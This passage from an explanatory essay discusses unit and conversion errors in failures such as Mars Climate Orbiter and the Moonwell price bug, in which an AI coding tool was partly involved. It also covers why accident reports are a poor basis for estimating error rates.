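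An AI tool had at least partly developed the faulty changes, and a security auditor first attributed the error to the model Claude Opus 4.6. The auditor later softened this claim, saying that senior developers could have made the same mistake, and criticised the project's testing instead. So the case doesn't establish whether the model or a person chose the wrong rate, or whether AI tools make such errors more often than people do.

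Better testing should have caught the error. The price was wrong by a factor of about 2,000, so a test that compared it with the market price would have failed, but not one whose expected value was copied from the code's own output.

### Accidents and error rates

Accident reports cover only cases where something failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often unit errors occur or how often checks catch them. If Mars Climate Orbiter had reached orbit, perhaps nobody would have examined its thruster file so closely. Other missions may have had similar errors that somebody corrected or that were too small to matter.

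The same problem affects broader lessons from accidents. The board's second report, NASA (2000), drew on seven other failure investigations and some successful missions. It attributes most mission failures and serious errors to poor communication or a failure to follow existing processes. Even if this is right, it doesn't tell us how dangerous these lapses are, because successful missions may have had them just as often. Likewise, we can't judge how informative a unit mismatch is without knowing how many working programs contain one.

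The number of accidents "caused by" unit errors depends on how investigators define a cause. NASA's rules define the root cause as the first event in the chain that better procedures, or people following them, could have controlled. For Mars Climate Orbiter, the root cause was the unit error, while the unresolved discrepancies and the missing course correction were contributing causes. Lockwood, who had a broader remit, treated the wrong conversion factor as one of many causes.

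Accident reports probably also overrepresent unit errors of a moderate size. The orbiter's thruster figures were wrong by a factor of 4.45 and the airliner's fuel weight by a factor of 2.2. Both errors were large enough to be dangerous but small enough for the results to look plausible. A fuel weight wrong by a factor of a thousand would almost certainly have stopped the flight in Montreal. Moonwell's much larger error still got through, perhaps because nobody looked at the price before the program began using it.
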